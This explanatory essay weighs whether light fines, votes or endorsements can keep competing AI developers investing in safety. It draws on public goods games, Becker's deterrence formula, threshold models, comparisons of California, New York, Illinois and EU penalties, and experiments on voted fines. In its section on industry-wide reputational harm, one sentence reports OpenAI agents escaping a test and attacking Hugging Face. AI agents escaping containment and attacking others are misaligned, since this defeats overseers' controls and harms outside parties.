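# Whether Light Penalties or Public Endorsement Sustain AI Developers' Shared Investment in Safety

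## Why costly safety measures are a shared problem for competing developers

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also spend money and time on precautions such as guarding their models against theft, testing them before release and sometimes holding a product back. A developer pays for its precautions alone, but part of the benefit goes to the public and to its competitors. Each developer therefore has a reason to spend less than would be best for them all and to rely on the others' precautions. Some researchers think that only large penalties and outside checks can sustain this spending, while others think that small fines, public promises or the approval of peers can do it.

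In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, describe investment in safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each believes it gains by not cooperating. Cooperation here covers only safety, so companies that all maintain an acceptable level of care can still compete over research and products.

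### Which measures benefit rivals

A shared safety measure is a costly precaution by one developer that also benefits other developers and the public. For example, a developer that secures its model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) against theft also protects anyone the thieves would have used the model to attack. Another example is containment, which means testing a model inside an isolated computer system so that a failure there harms nobody outside.

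In outside evaluation, independent specialists examine a developer's models and safeguards. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its internal systems, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Incident reporting means telling the authorities or other developers about a failure. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains.

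A developer can also delay a release until it has evidence that the system is safe enough. This may well cost more than any other measure, because the first developer to release can lock in customers and hire scarce researchers. Askell and colleagues concede, though, that latecomers to a market sometimes do better than pioneers.

Rivals get some of the benefit of a developer's safety research because they can learn from it. Goodfire plans to publish what it discovers at OpenAI, so any competitor will be able to read it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market probably undersupplies exploratory safety research, partly for this reason and partly because its costs come upfront.

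When one developer prevents an accident, its rivals benefit too, because an accident at one developer can bring harm, distrust and investigation to all of them. The firmest evidence for this comes from another industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied American chemical companies and found that accidents at one firm harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less after the firms formed a body to regulate themselves. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, likewise observes that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to self-regulate.

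The evidence for AI is thinner. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and that when California sued over the attack, OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The question was about AI companies in general, so the poll shows distrust of the whole industry but not how much of it came from one accident. California's lawsuit named only OpenAI, so the developer at fault still bore a cost that its rivals avoided.

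Economists call something a public good if everyone in a group benefits from it, whether or not they contributed to it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) adds the usual second condition, that one party's use leaves no less for the others. An industry's reputation for being careful meets both conditions. A developer that benefits from this reputation while contributing little or nothing to it is free-riding.

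### A game with three developers

A standard model of free-riding is the linear public goods game. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, used a version with three players in an experiment on Swiss students, and their numbers serve equally well for three AI developers. Each developer holds 20 points. It can keep them or contribute any part of them to shared safety measures. Every point that anyone contributes returns 0.5 points to each of the three, contributors and free-riders alike. If *g* is a developer's own contribution and *G* the total from all three, that developer ends with

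20 − *g* + 0.5 × *G*.

A developer gets back only half a point for each point it contributes. If all three developers care only about their own points, none contributes, and each ends with the 20 it started with. But each point contributed returns 1.5 points to the group as a whole, so if all three contributed everything, *G* would be 60 and each would end with 30.

Tyran and Feld then added a law that required full contribution and fined anyone who gave less. They tried fines of 4 and 14 points. The table shows one developer's final points under each arrangement.

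| What the other two do | It contributes 20 | It contributes 0, no fine | It contributes 0, fine of 4 | It contributes 0, fine of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute 20 | 30 | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| One contributes 20, the other 0 | 20 | 30 | 26 | 16 |
| Neither contributes | 10 | 20 | 16 | 6 |

Without a fine, a developer that contributes nothing ends up 10 points better off than if it had contributed all 20, whatever the others do. It keeps the 20 points but loses the 10 that contributing them would have returned to it (20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10). A penalty is light if the violator's expected loss from it is smaller than the gain from skimping, and deterrent if the expected loss is larger. A penalty that is certain to follow is therefore light below 10 points and deterrent above 10. If the penalty is uncertain, the expected loss also depends on its probability, so a fine of 14 that reaches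 only half of all violators has an expected loss of 7 and is light.

A light penalty leaves players who care only about points poorer than they would be without the law, and no safer. With a fine of 4, all three still contribute nothing, so each pays the fine and ends with 16 points.

In the game, players are identical, choose once and simultaneously, and never learn who did what. But AI developers interact repeatedly, so one can respond to another's skimping on safety by skimping too. Askell and colleagues therefore think that models of a single encounter understate the prospects for cooperation.

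### When a developer wants to invest if the others do

The game as it stands is a dilemma because a developer does better by free-riding even when it is sure that the others will contribute. In a coordination game, a developer prefers to invest if the others do, and holds back only for fear that they will not. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites the development of common AI platforms as a case where individual and collective interests mostly align, and competitive AI races as a case where they diverge.

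Changing one number in the table turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose customers desert a developer that skimps while both its rivals invest, so that it ends with 25 points instead of 40. The developer then does better by investing if both rivals invest (30 points against 25) and by skimping if both skimp (20 against 10), so its choice depends on what it expects them to do. If it expects both to invest with probability *p* and neither to invest otherwise, investing yields 10 + 20*p* points on average and skimping yields 20 + 5*p*, so investing is better when *p* is above two thirds. In the original dilemma, skimping yields 20 + 20*p*, which is 10 points more than investing at every value of *p*.

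In the coordination game, a believable announcement could be enough to get developers to invest without any penalty, if it persuaded each one that the others would very probably invest. In the dilemma, the same announcement does not change the choice of a developer that counts only its own points.

People in experiments often consider more than their own payoffs. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute if, and to the extent that, they expect others to. They treat a dilemma much as if it were a coordination game. These experiments don't establish whether companies behave the same way or which game AI developers are in. Askell and colleagues leave open whether competition in AI will produce a collective action problem, and how bad it would be.

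### Safety work that pays for itself

Much safety work needs no outside encouragement, because customers pay less for a product they know is unsafe, accidents damage a company's reputation, and injured parties can sue. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Each agency can reduce such errors by training the model further on its own data, and competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in this than would maximise the industry's profits.

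The supplier, by contrast, may invest too little in safety training, because the training improves the model for every agency at once but the fees it negotiates do not return the whole benefit to it. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it supports the claim that markets reward care in avoiding everyday failures but cannot show whether they reward precautions against a disaster.

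The three-developer game can represent the same idea as the share of each contributed point that returns to the contributor. If a measure returned more than one point for each point contributed, every developer would adopt it unprompted. At a return of 0.9 the dilemma remains, but free-riding gains a developer only 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2 points, so a fine of 4 deters it. A fine that is too light to deter free-riding on one safety measure can therefore be large enough for another.

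If each of the three developers gets back less than a third of a point for every point spent, they lose even as a group, because they receive less than a point in total. The public may still gain a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this can happen because many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image suffers harm that the developer of the image generator does not. Developers have no common financial interest in such measures, so pressure from one another is less likely to help.

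### Endorsements, and rules with and without force

An endorsement is a public statement of support for a rule or safety practice, and it can come from those the rule binds. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, players could endorse the fine by voting to adopt it. The AI developer Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a law that applies to Anthropic itself. Brookings notes that the law's requirements largely matched what the company said it was already doing, so the endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a new cost.

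Peers can also endorse what one developer does or proposes. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Public endorsement shows up mainly in opinion polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A developer can learn something about its rivals' intentions from their statements, whereas it learns what customers and voters want from polls.

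Safety rules can be mandatory or voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By early December, the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

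A mandatory rule can still carry a light penalty. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Whether that is light depends on how much the developer saved by breaking the rule and how many violations the state can prove.

### Four positions

Economists in the deterrence tradition hold that developers will keep contributing to safety only if skimping costs them more than it saves. Some legal scholars reply that a light penalty can be enough because of its expressive effect, meaning that a rule can change behaviour by conveying what is right or what others will do. A more pessimistic view is that a light penalty can lower compliance, since people may treat it as the price of skimping and stop feeling obliged to contribute. Advocates of escalation would start with mild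 measures and move to harsher ones if violations continue, so that the threat of a heavy penalty reinforces the light one.

Settling the disagreement requires knowing whether approval changes what firms do, whether AI developers have kept commitments that nobody enforced, and what happens to cooperation when outsiders cannot observe safety work or when developers race one another.

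## The case that only large penalties work

The modern deterrence argument comes from Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), which uses economics to work out how governments should combat illegal behaviour. A government can choose how much to spend on catching offenders, which affects how many it catches, and the size and form of the punishment. In their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) count regulators and inspectors among the enforcers, so the argument also covers companies.

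Suppose a developer saves an amount *B* by skimping on a shared safety measure. A regulator detects and proves the violation with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *F*. A developer that cares only about money complies if

*p* × *F* ≥ *B*.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. In the three-developer game, where *B* is 10 points, a regulator that catches half of all violators must set the fine at 20 points or more, because 0.5 × 20 = 10. If it catches one in four, the fine must be 40 or more, and if one in ten, 100 or more.

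A government can therefore make up for weak detection with a larger fine. This is tempting because inspectors cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* puts the social cost of a fine at roughly zero for this reason.

Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker aimed to minimise society's total loss, which means tolerating some crime because fighting it is costly too. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, compares two simple rules, a penalty equal to the damage done and a penalty just large enough to deter, and shows that both are special cases of a more general one. In the game, when a developer contributes nothing, each of its two rivals loses 10 points. The expected penalty would be 20 points under the first rule and 10 under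 the second, so either would stop the free-riding. The rules lead to different behaviour when a precaution costs a developer more than it is worth to everyone else. A developer facing a penalty equal to the damage would then skip the precaution and pay the penalty, which an economist would call the right outcome.

The formula assumes that developers consider only money, so it can't be used as evidence that they do. Deterrence theorists can argue that companies fit the assumption better than individuals do, since a company that gives up profit out of principle may lose ground to rivals that don't. Tyran and Feld's laboratory experiment gives them some support, because players contributed far more under the fine of 14 than under no fine.

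### The penalties now in AI law

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws with fines for developers of the most capable models. The last row of the table gives the penalties in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Law | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
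| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 101 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine since August 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, 30 per cent for repeat offences | Never |

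AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, shows that a large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework (the published plan for managing catastrophic risks). Only the state's attorney general can sue. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows that New York's penalty clause covers the same four violations.

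The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version the state Senate passed, adds a fifth violation, failing to have an independent auditor check compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same maximum fines for the version the governor signed. Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration statement, and so can New York, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. At that rate, a developer that never registered would owe $365,000 a year.

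The European fine applies when a provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 per cent of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

To a deterrence theorist, the size of the fines in the American laws matters less than the fact that each developer writes the framework it must follow. In California, a developer that wants to spend less on safety can weaken its framework, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and then comply with the weaker version. Because it has not broken its framework, *F* is zero, and raising the maximum fine would not change its decision.

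The maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have risen with the size of the model. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. For a model whose training used $1 billion of computing, it would have been $100 million and $300 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, these penalties would have applied if a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its framework even if nobody comes to harm, but the maximum is a tenth or less of what SB 1047 allowed.

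### How the fines compare with revenue

Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes and $3 million about every 34. Three per cent of a year's revenue is $1.41 billion, or about 11 days' worth. To reach the same sum, California would have to prove 1,410 violations, each penalized at the $1 million maximum.

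These figures overstate the European fine. A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, whereas Article 101 uses turnover in the preceding financial year. The two can differ greatly for a fast-growing company. If a company with a run rate of $47 billion had earned a fifth of that in the previous financial year, its maximum fine would be $282 million, about two days of revenue at the current rate.

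Revenue is also the wrong measure, because it shows only whether a company would notice a fine. The formula requires the gain from skimping, which is not known, so it can only give the largest gain that each fine could deter. If the regulator catches half of all violators, a fine of $1 million deters skimping that saves up to $500,000, a fine of $3 million up to $1.5 million, and a fine of $1.41 billion up to $705 million.

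At even odds of detection, a $1 million fine under California's SB 53 could deter only violations that gain a company less than $500,000. Some duties under the law probably cost less than that to meet. Publishing a report on a model that the company has already tested takes mainly staff time, so the fine may be enough to deter a company from skipping it. Delaying a release can cost far more. A company with an annual run rate of $47 billion takes in about $900 million a week, and if a week's delay lost it only 1 per cent of that, skipping the delay would save $9 million, or 18 times the largest gain that the fine could deter.

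### Why legislators chose small fines

California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million in amendments made "to address opposition concerns," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In the formula, these changes reduced *F* by nine tenths and removed a way to raise *p*.

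The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days in which a company could correct a violation without penalty. They are right that the rules are new and that honest developers will make mistakes. But SB 53 already ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so a higher maximum would not require a court to impose a large fine for a late form. It also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A deterrence theorist would object to the 60 days, because a developer that can correct a violation without penalty after being caught has little reason to comply before then.

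New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. A later amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* quotes Governor Kathy Hochul as saying that the law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Uniform rules simplify compliance for companies, but both states' fines could still be too low.

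Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence against heavy fines than it may appear. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists steep penalties among SB 1047's most controversial provisions. But in his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

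A better defence of the small fines is that SB 53 has a modest aim. The committee's analysis describes it as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it required disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. If legislators mainly want developers to publish what they do, the fine only has to outweigh the gain from keeping quiet, which is small for most documents. The deterrence theorist answers that developers with something serious to hide gain most from silence, so the fine is weakest where disclosure matters most. Anthropic also warned in its letter that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, which lends some weight to the wider worry.

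None of these reasons shows that small fines change what developers do. Legislators had to pass a bill over industry opposition, and a deterrence theorist can accept that $1 million was the largest fine they could get and still expect it not to deter developers.

### Heavy fines and concealment

A larger fine gives a developer more reason to hide violations or fight the fine in court. Suppose that doing so would cut its chance of paying from one half to one quarter. That reduction would be worth $250,000 if the fine were $1 million, and about $350 million if it were $1.41 billion. The expected cost of the larger fine would fall from about $700 million to $350 million, so the fine alone would no longer deter a violation that gains the developer $500 million.

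The danger is greatest where regulators rely on developers to report their own failures. Imagine a developer that has broken its framework and then suffers an incident that would expose the breach. If it reports the incident, it pays the fine *F*. If it hides the incident, the authorities find out with probability *q*, and it then pays *F* plus a second fine *C* for failing to report. Hiding is cheaper on average if

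*q* × (*F* + *C*) < *F*.

Under SB 53 the maximum fine is $1 million for breaking the framework and another $1 million for not reporting, so hiding a breach is cheaper than reporting it if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. If legislators raised the fine for breaking the framework to $10 million and left the other at $1 million, hiding would be cheaper at any chance of discovery below 91 per cent. The heavier fine might prevent some breaches, but the regulator would hear about fewer of those that still happened.

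Deterrence theorists would reply that this is an argument for punishing concealment more heavily than the original violation. If the authorities discover one hidden incident in four, *C* must be at least three times *F* to make reporting the better choice. No American law in the table has such a gap between the two maximums. The European rules set the same maximum for both. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access to its model risks the same 3 per cent fine as for the original violation.

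Lawmakers can also make discovery more likely or reporting less risky. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on safety incidents and report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, but it does not protect contractors, such as outside testers. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so developers face less bad publicity for reporting.

Litigation is a harder objection to answer. A company may settle a $1 million case because fighting it would cost more, but it has a strong reason to contest a $1 billion fine for years. The deterrence theorist can reply that legal bills add to the cost of breaking the rules. But the state pays legal bills too, and a regulator with few lawyers may bring fewer cases, which lowers *p*.

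### Harm too large to pay for

A fine cannot take more than a company has. In the game, a developer that contributes nothing while both rivals contribute everything ends with 40 points. If the regulator catches one violator in ten, deterring this developer would take a fine of 100 points, which it cannot pay. The regulator must therefore catch at least one violator in four. If neither rival contributes, the developer has only 20 points to lose, and the regulator must catch at least half. A regulator can save money by inspecting less and fining more, but only until the fine equals everything the developer has.

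The problem is worst for catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The worst cases that researchers worry about are far larger. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution prevents $1 billion in expected damage. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whatever a court orders it to pay, so the precaution saves it only $100 million in expected payments. The developer will skip the precaution, and no fine imposed after the disaster, however large, would change that choice.

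Proponents of large penalties reply that regulators should fine developers for skipping a precaution instead of waiting for a disaster. Skipping it saves the developer at most $500 million, so if the regulator catches half of all violators, a fine of $1 billion is enough, and the company can pay that with 1 per cent of its assets. The expected fine has to match only what the developer saves, which is usually far less than the harm it risks. On this view, SB 53 and Article 101 are right to punish conduct that has not yet hurt anyone, and the American laws' only faults are that their fines are too small and that they let developers set their own standard.

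Governments also have punishments other than fines. Polinsky and Shavell treat the choice between fines and imprisonment as a basic question of enforcement, and prison can deter an executive whose company could not pay a fine. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its provider. For a company that earns much more than 3 per cent of its revenue in Europe, a long exclusion would cost more than the largest fine.

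Punishing conduct before any harm occurs requires better detection. After a disaster, everyone knows that something went wrong, but a regulator that wants to fine a developer for skipping a precaution has to discover the omission while the model still appears to work well.

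## The case that light penalties work by changing expectations

Many laws carry penalties too small to deter anyone who weighs the fine against the gain, yet most people still obey them. Tyran and Feld give the example of littering, where the expected fine is so low that people who cared only about money would drop their rubbish wherever it suited them, but many don't. Deterrence theorists can reply that these people overestimate the fine or fear their neighbours' disapproval. According to the expressive theory of law, people obey because they learn from the rule what is right and what others are likely to do.

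The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), argued that lawmakers can use a law to change social norms as well as to punish. Robert Cooter's *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998) focuses on expectations. If people follow a norm only when enough others do, a new law can raise compliance from a few people to nearly everyone. Richard McAdams, in *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), reasoned that because people want approval, they adjust their conduct when a new law gives them evidence of what the public approves of.

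The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole put these ideas into a mathematical model in *Laws and Norms* (2011). People in the model want others to think well of them but are unsure what most others value. Legislators know more about this, so people can infer from a law how others will judge them. They may also draw an unwelcome conclusion, such as inferring from a stiff fine that few people behave well without one. A legislator who allows for these inferences may therefore want a heavier or lighter penalty than one who thinks only about deterrence.

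If the theory holds for companies, California's SB 53 could increase spending on safety even where its $1 million fine deters nobody. Developers would have to conclude from the law that their rivals will comply, and care whether they do.

### Ten developers who watch one another

Suppose ten developers, A to J, are each deciding whether to follow a safety rule. Each has a threshold, the smallest number of others it must expect to comply before it will comply too.

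| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

A complies whatever the others do. B needs one other to comply, so it follows A, and C needs two, so it follows A and B. D needs four but sees only three, so compliance stops there. But if all ten complied, each would see nine others complying, which is enough even for J, and none would want to stop.

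If D's threshold falls from 4 to 3, D joins, which gives E the four compliant developers it needs. E's compliance gives F its five, and so on until J joins. A small change in one developer's attitude has raised compliance from three developers to ten.

A light penalty can produce such a change. In the three-developer coordination game described earlier, a developer invested in safety only if it was more than two thirds sure that its rivals would. Add a fine of 4 points for skimping. If *p* is the probability that both rivals invest, skimping now yields 16 + 5*p* points on average, while investing still yields 10 + 20*p*. Investing is better when

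10 + 20*p* > 16 + 5*p*, or *p* > 0.4.

A developer that is sure its rivals will skimp still skimps, because doing so gains it 6 points even after the fine. But a developer that thinks its rivals are equally likely to invest or skimp now invests, whereas it would have skimped without the fine. In the original dilemma, by contrast, the fine only reduces the advantage of skimping from 10 points to 6, whatever the developer expects of its rivals.

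A rule can also work without changing anyone's threshold. D and E will each comply only if four others do, and three already comply. If each became convinced that the other would comply, both would comply, and F to J would follow. A well-publicised law could convince them, because each would know that the other had heard of it.

The arrangement is fragile. Suppose that all ten comply and A then visibly stops. Each of the other nine now sees only eight others complying. J needs nine, so it leaves. I then sees seven when it needs eight, so it leaves too, and the departures continue down the list until B is alone and also stops complying. How far compliance falls depends on who leaves first. If J leaves first, the other nine stay. If E leaves first, F to J follow, and only A, B, C and D remain. A's departure does the most damage, even though A needed no encouragement to comply. If the penalty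 were heavy enough to deter each developer separately, A's departure would not lead any of the others to leave.

These thresholds are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If E needed five others instead of four, lowering D's threshold would bring in only D. A light rule can therefore have a very large effect or almost none, and a legislator who doesn't know the developers' thresholds cannot predict which.

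### A vote on a fine

Tyran and Feld tested the theory on 102 undergraduates in business, law and economics at the University of St. Gallen. The students played the three-player game for cash, once and anonymously, so they had no reason to fear shaming or to build a reputation. The experimenters imposed the fines on 42 of them, and the other 60 voted in groups of three on whether to have a fine.

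The table shows how much players contributed on average, as a percentage of their 20 points.

| Fine for contributing less than 20 | Imposed | Accepted by vote | Rejected by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | | |
| 4 points (light) | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| 14 points (deterrent) | 93% | 96% | 15% |

When the experimenters imposed the light fine, players contributed slightly more than they did with no fine, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly two thirds of them contributed less than the rule required and were fined 4 points. When the imposed fine was 14 points, only 3 of 42 players contributed less than required. A deterrence theorist would have predicted all the results so far, except that players contributed 30 per cent when there was no fine.

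That theorist would have more trouble explaining the votes. A player who expects everyone to care only about points should vote against the light fine, because it would take points from all three players without making any of them contribute. Yet half the players voted for it. In the groups that accepted it, 58 per cent of players contributed everything and 28 per cent contributed nothing.

The gap between 38 and 64 per cent is the fairest measure of what the vote added, because players in both cases faced the same fine. The evidence for this gap is moderate, since a difference that large would turn up by chance about four times in a hundred if voting had no effect. The gap between 64 and 22 per cent is wider, but it compares groups that had a fine with groups that had none. Tyran and Feld also think that rejecting a rule tends to reduce cooperation, which would widen this gap further. Groups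 that rejected a fine did contribute less than groups never offered one, although the difference could have been due to chance.

When groups voted to adopt a rule with a light fine, about 42 per cent of players still broke it, compared with 4 per cent when the fine was heavy. That may be tolerable in this game, where each contribution adds a little to the total, but it would be a poor result for securing model weights if thieves need only one careless developer.

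These figures come from a 2002 working paper. In the journal version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, Tyran and Feld (2006) also conclude that a light penalty fails when someone else imposes it and that compliance is much better when the group chooses it.

### Why the vote made a difference

The vote might only have revealed which groups were already cooperative, which economists call a selection effect. Some people contribute whatever the rules are, and they may also favor fines. If chance put two of them in the same group, the fine would pass and contributions would be high, but not because of the fine.

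To check for it, Tyran and Feld separated players by how they had voted on the light fine.

| Player's own vote | Contribution where the fine passed | Contribution where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62% | 17% |
| No | 68% | 23% |

Yes-voters contributed only 17 per cent in groups that rejected the fine, which suggests they were not people who contribute regardless. No-voters contributed 68 per cent on average once the fine had passed, as much as yes-voters, whereas a selection effect would predict that they free-ride. But that average covers at most twelve people, because twelve groups accepted the light fine and a group that accepts a proposal can contain at most one no-voter.

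Tyran and Feld attribute the results to what players expected of each other. Each player wrote down in advance how much they would contribute, and how much they expected the others to contribute, if neither, one or both of the others voted for the light fine. They earned extra for an accurate forecast. On average, players expected the others to contribute about 25 per cent of the maximum if neither voted for the fine and about 95 per cent if both did. Players tended to contribute more when they expected more from the others. The yes-votes seem to have served as promises, and conditional cooperators responded to them.

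In groups that accepted the fine, no-voters contributed slightly more than yes-voters, which fits this explanation, although chance could easily produce differences this small. A no-voter in such a group knew that both other members had voted for the fine, while a yes-voter might have had only one other supporter. No-voters therefore had slightly better reason to expect cooperation.

But the experiment doesn't show whether players responded to learning how the others had voted or to having made the decision together. If learning the votes was enough, a public endorsement could have the same effect as a vote. If players had to make the decision themselves, a law passed by a legislature would lack what made the light fine work, no matter how many companies praised it.

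### Later tests of the vote

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment that could separate these possibilities. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four and had them play a two-person dilemma in changing pairs. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, that player earned 60 and the other 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would take 12 points from anyone who defected against a cooperator. A computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote. If it ignored the vote, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. The players learned whether it had followed or ignored the vote.

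Unlike the light fine in St. Gallen, this one exceeds what a player gains by betraying a cooperator (10 points), so it turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Cooperation is still risky, because a cooperator whose partner defects earns 10 points instead of 40. A player who cares only about points should cooperate only if at least 94 per cent sure that the partner will too.

Players who had voted for the fine cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the next round if their group had chosen it, and 58 per cent if the computer had imposed it. These players had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, so selection cannot explain the difference. Among players who had voted against the fine, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent. Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that the fine raised cooperation about 40 per cent more when players chose it than when the computer imposed it. In groups that adopted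 the fine, the fine itself accounted for about two thirds of the increase in cooperation, the act of choosing it for about a quarter, and selection for the small remainder.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran the experiment with another 148 students, telling each group whether at least two or at most two of its members had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, players who had voted for it and knew that at least one other member had too cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent among those whose group had chosen it. The researchers estimate that information about others' votes explains only about a fifth of the effect of voting. They suggest that choosing a rule may strengthen a norm or help players settle on the same course of action.

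Gallier (2017) came to a different conclusion in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*. His rule, like the light fine in St. Gallen, was too weak to deter, and players again contributed more after accepting it than after rejecting it. But once he controlled for selection and for what players learned from the vote, taking part in the decision did not directly explain the difference. Players whom the majority had overruled behaved differently from the others, and the effects cancelled out across the group. Still, people were more willing to follow a rule they had opposed if a majority had voted for it, which should encourage supporters of light rules.

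The two experiments used different games, which may explain why they disagree. A coordination game has two stable outcomes, and a shared decision could help players reach the better one. A dilemma has only one stable outcome for players who care only about their points, and a shared decision to cooperate does not make cooperating earn them more. *The Democracy Effect* confirmed the result in the data from Brown with a new method of analysis, but the same method showed no effect of voting in a task where a player's earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting seems to matter most when people have a reason to care what the others will do.

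The effect of a rule also seems to depend on what people think of authority. In *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017) ran a public goods game with students and workers in China, who cooperated most when someone else imposed the rule. Vollan and colleagues compared the players' values with their contributions and found that this result came from the players who most valued accepting authority. They conclude that a political institution works best where it matches the values of the people under it.

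*Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (2023) reviews experiments in which players could still gain by free-riding after they had adopted a rule. Many of these experiments show more cooperation under chosen rules than under imposed ones, but enough show no difference that the review does not treat the benefit as established. Other researchers have therefore often reproduced the St. Gallen result, but have sometimes failed to.

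### Imposed rules that worked anyway

The expressive theory does not require a vote, since Sunstein and Cooter were writing about ordinary legislation, which most people never vote on. The failure of the imposed light fine in St. Gallen therefore counts against the theory. Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, found more support for it among 108 students at the University of Siena, who played in groups of six with 20 tokens each.

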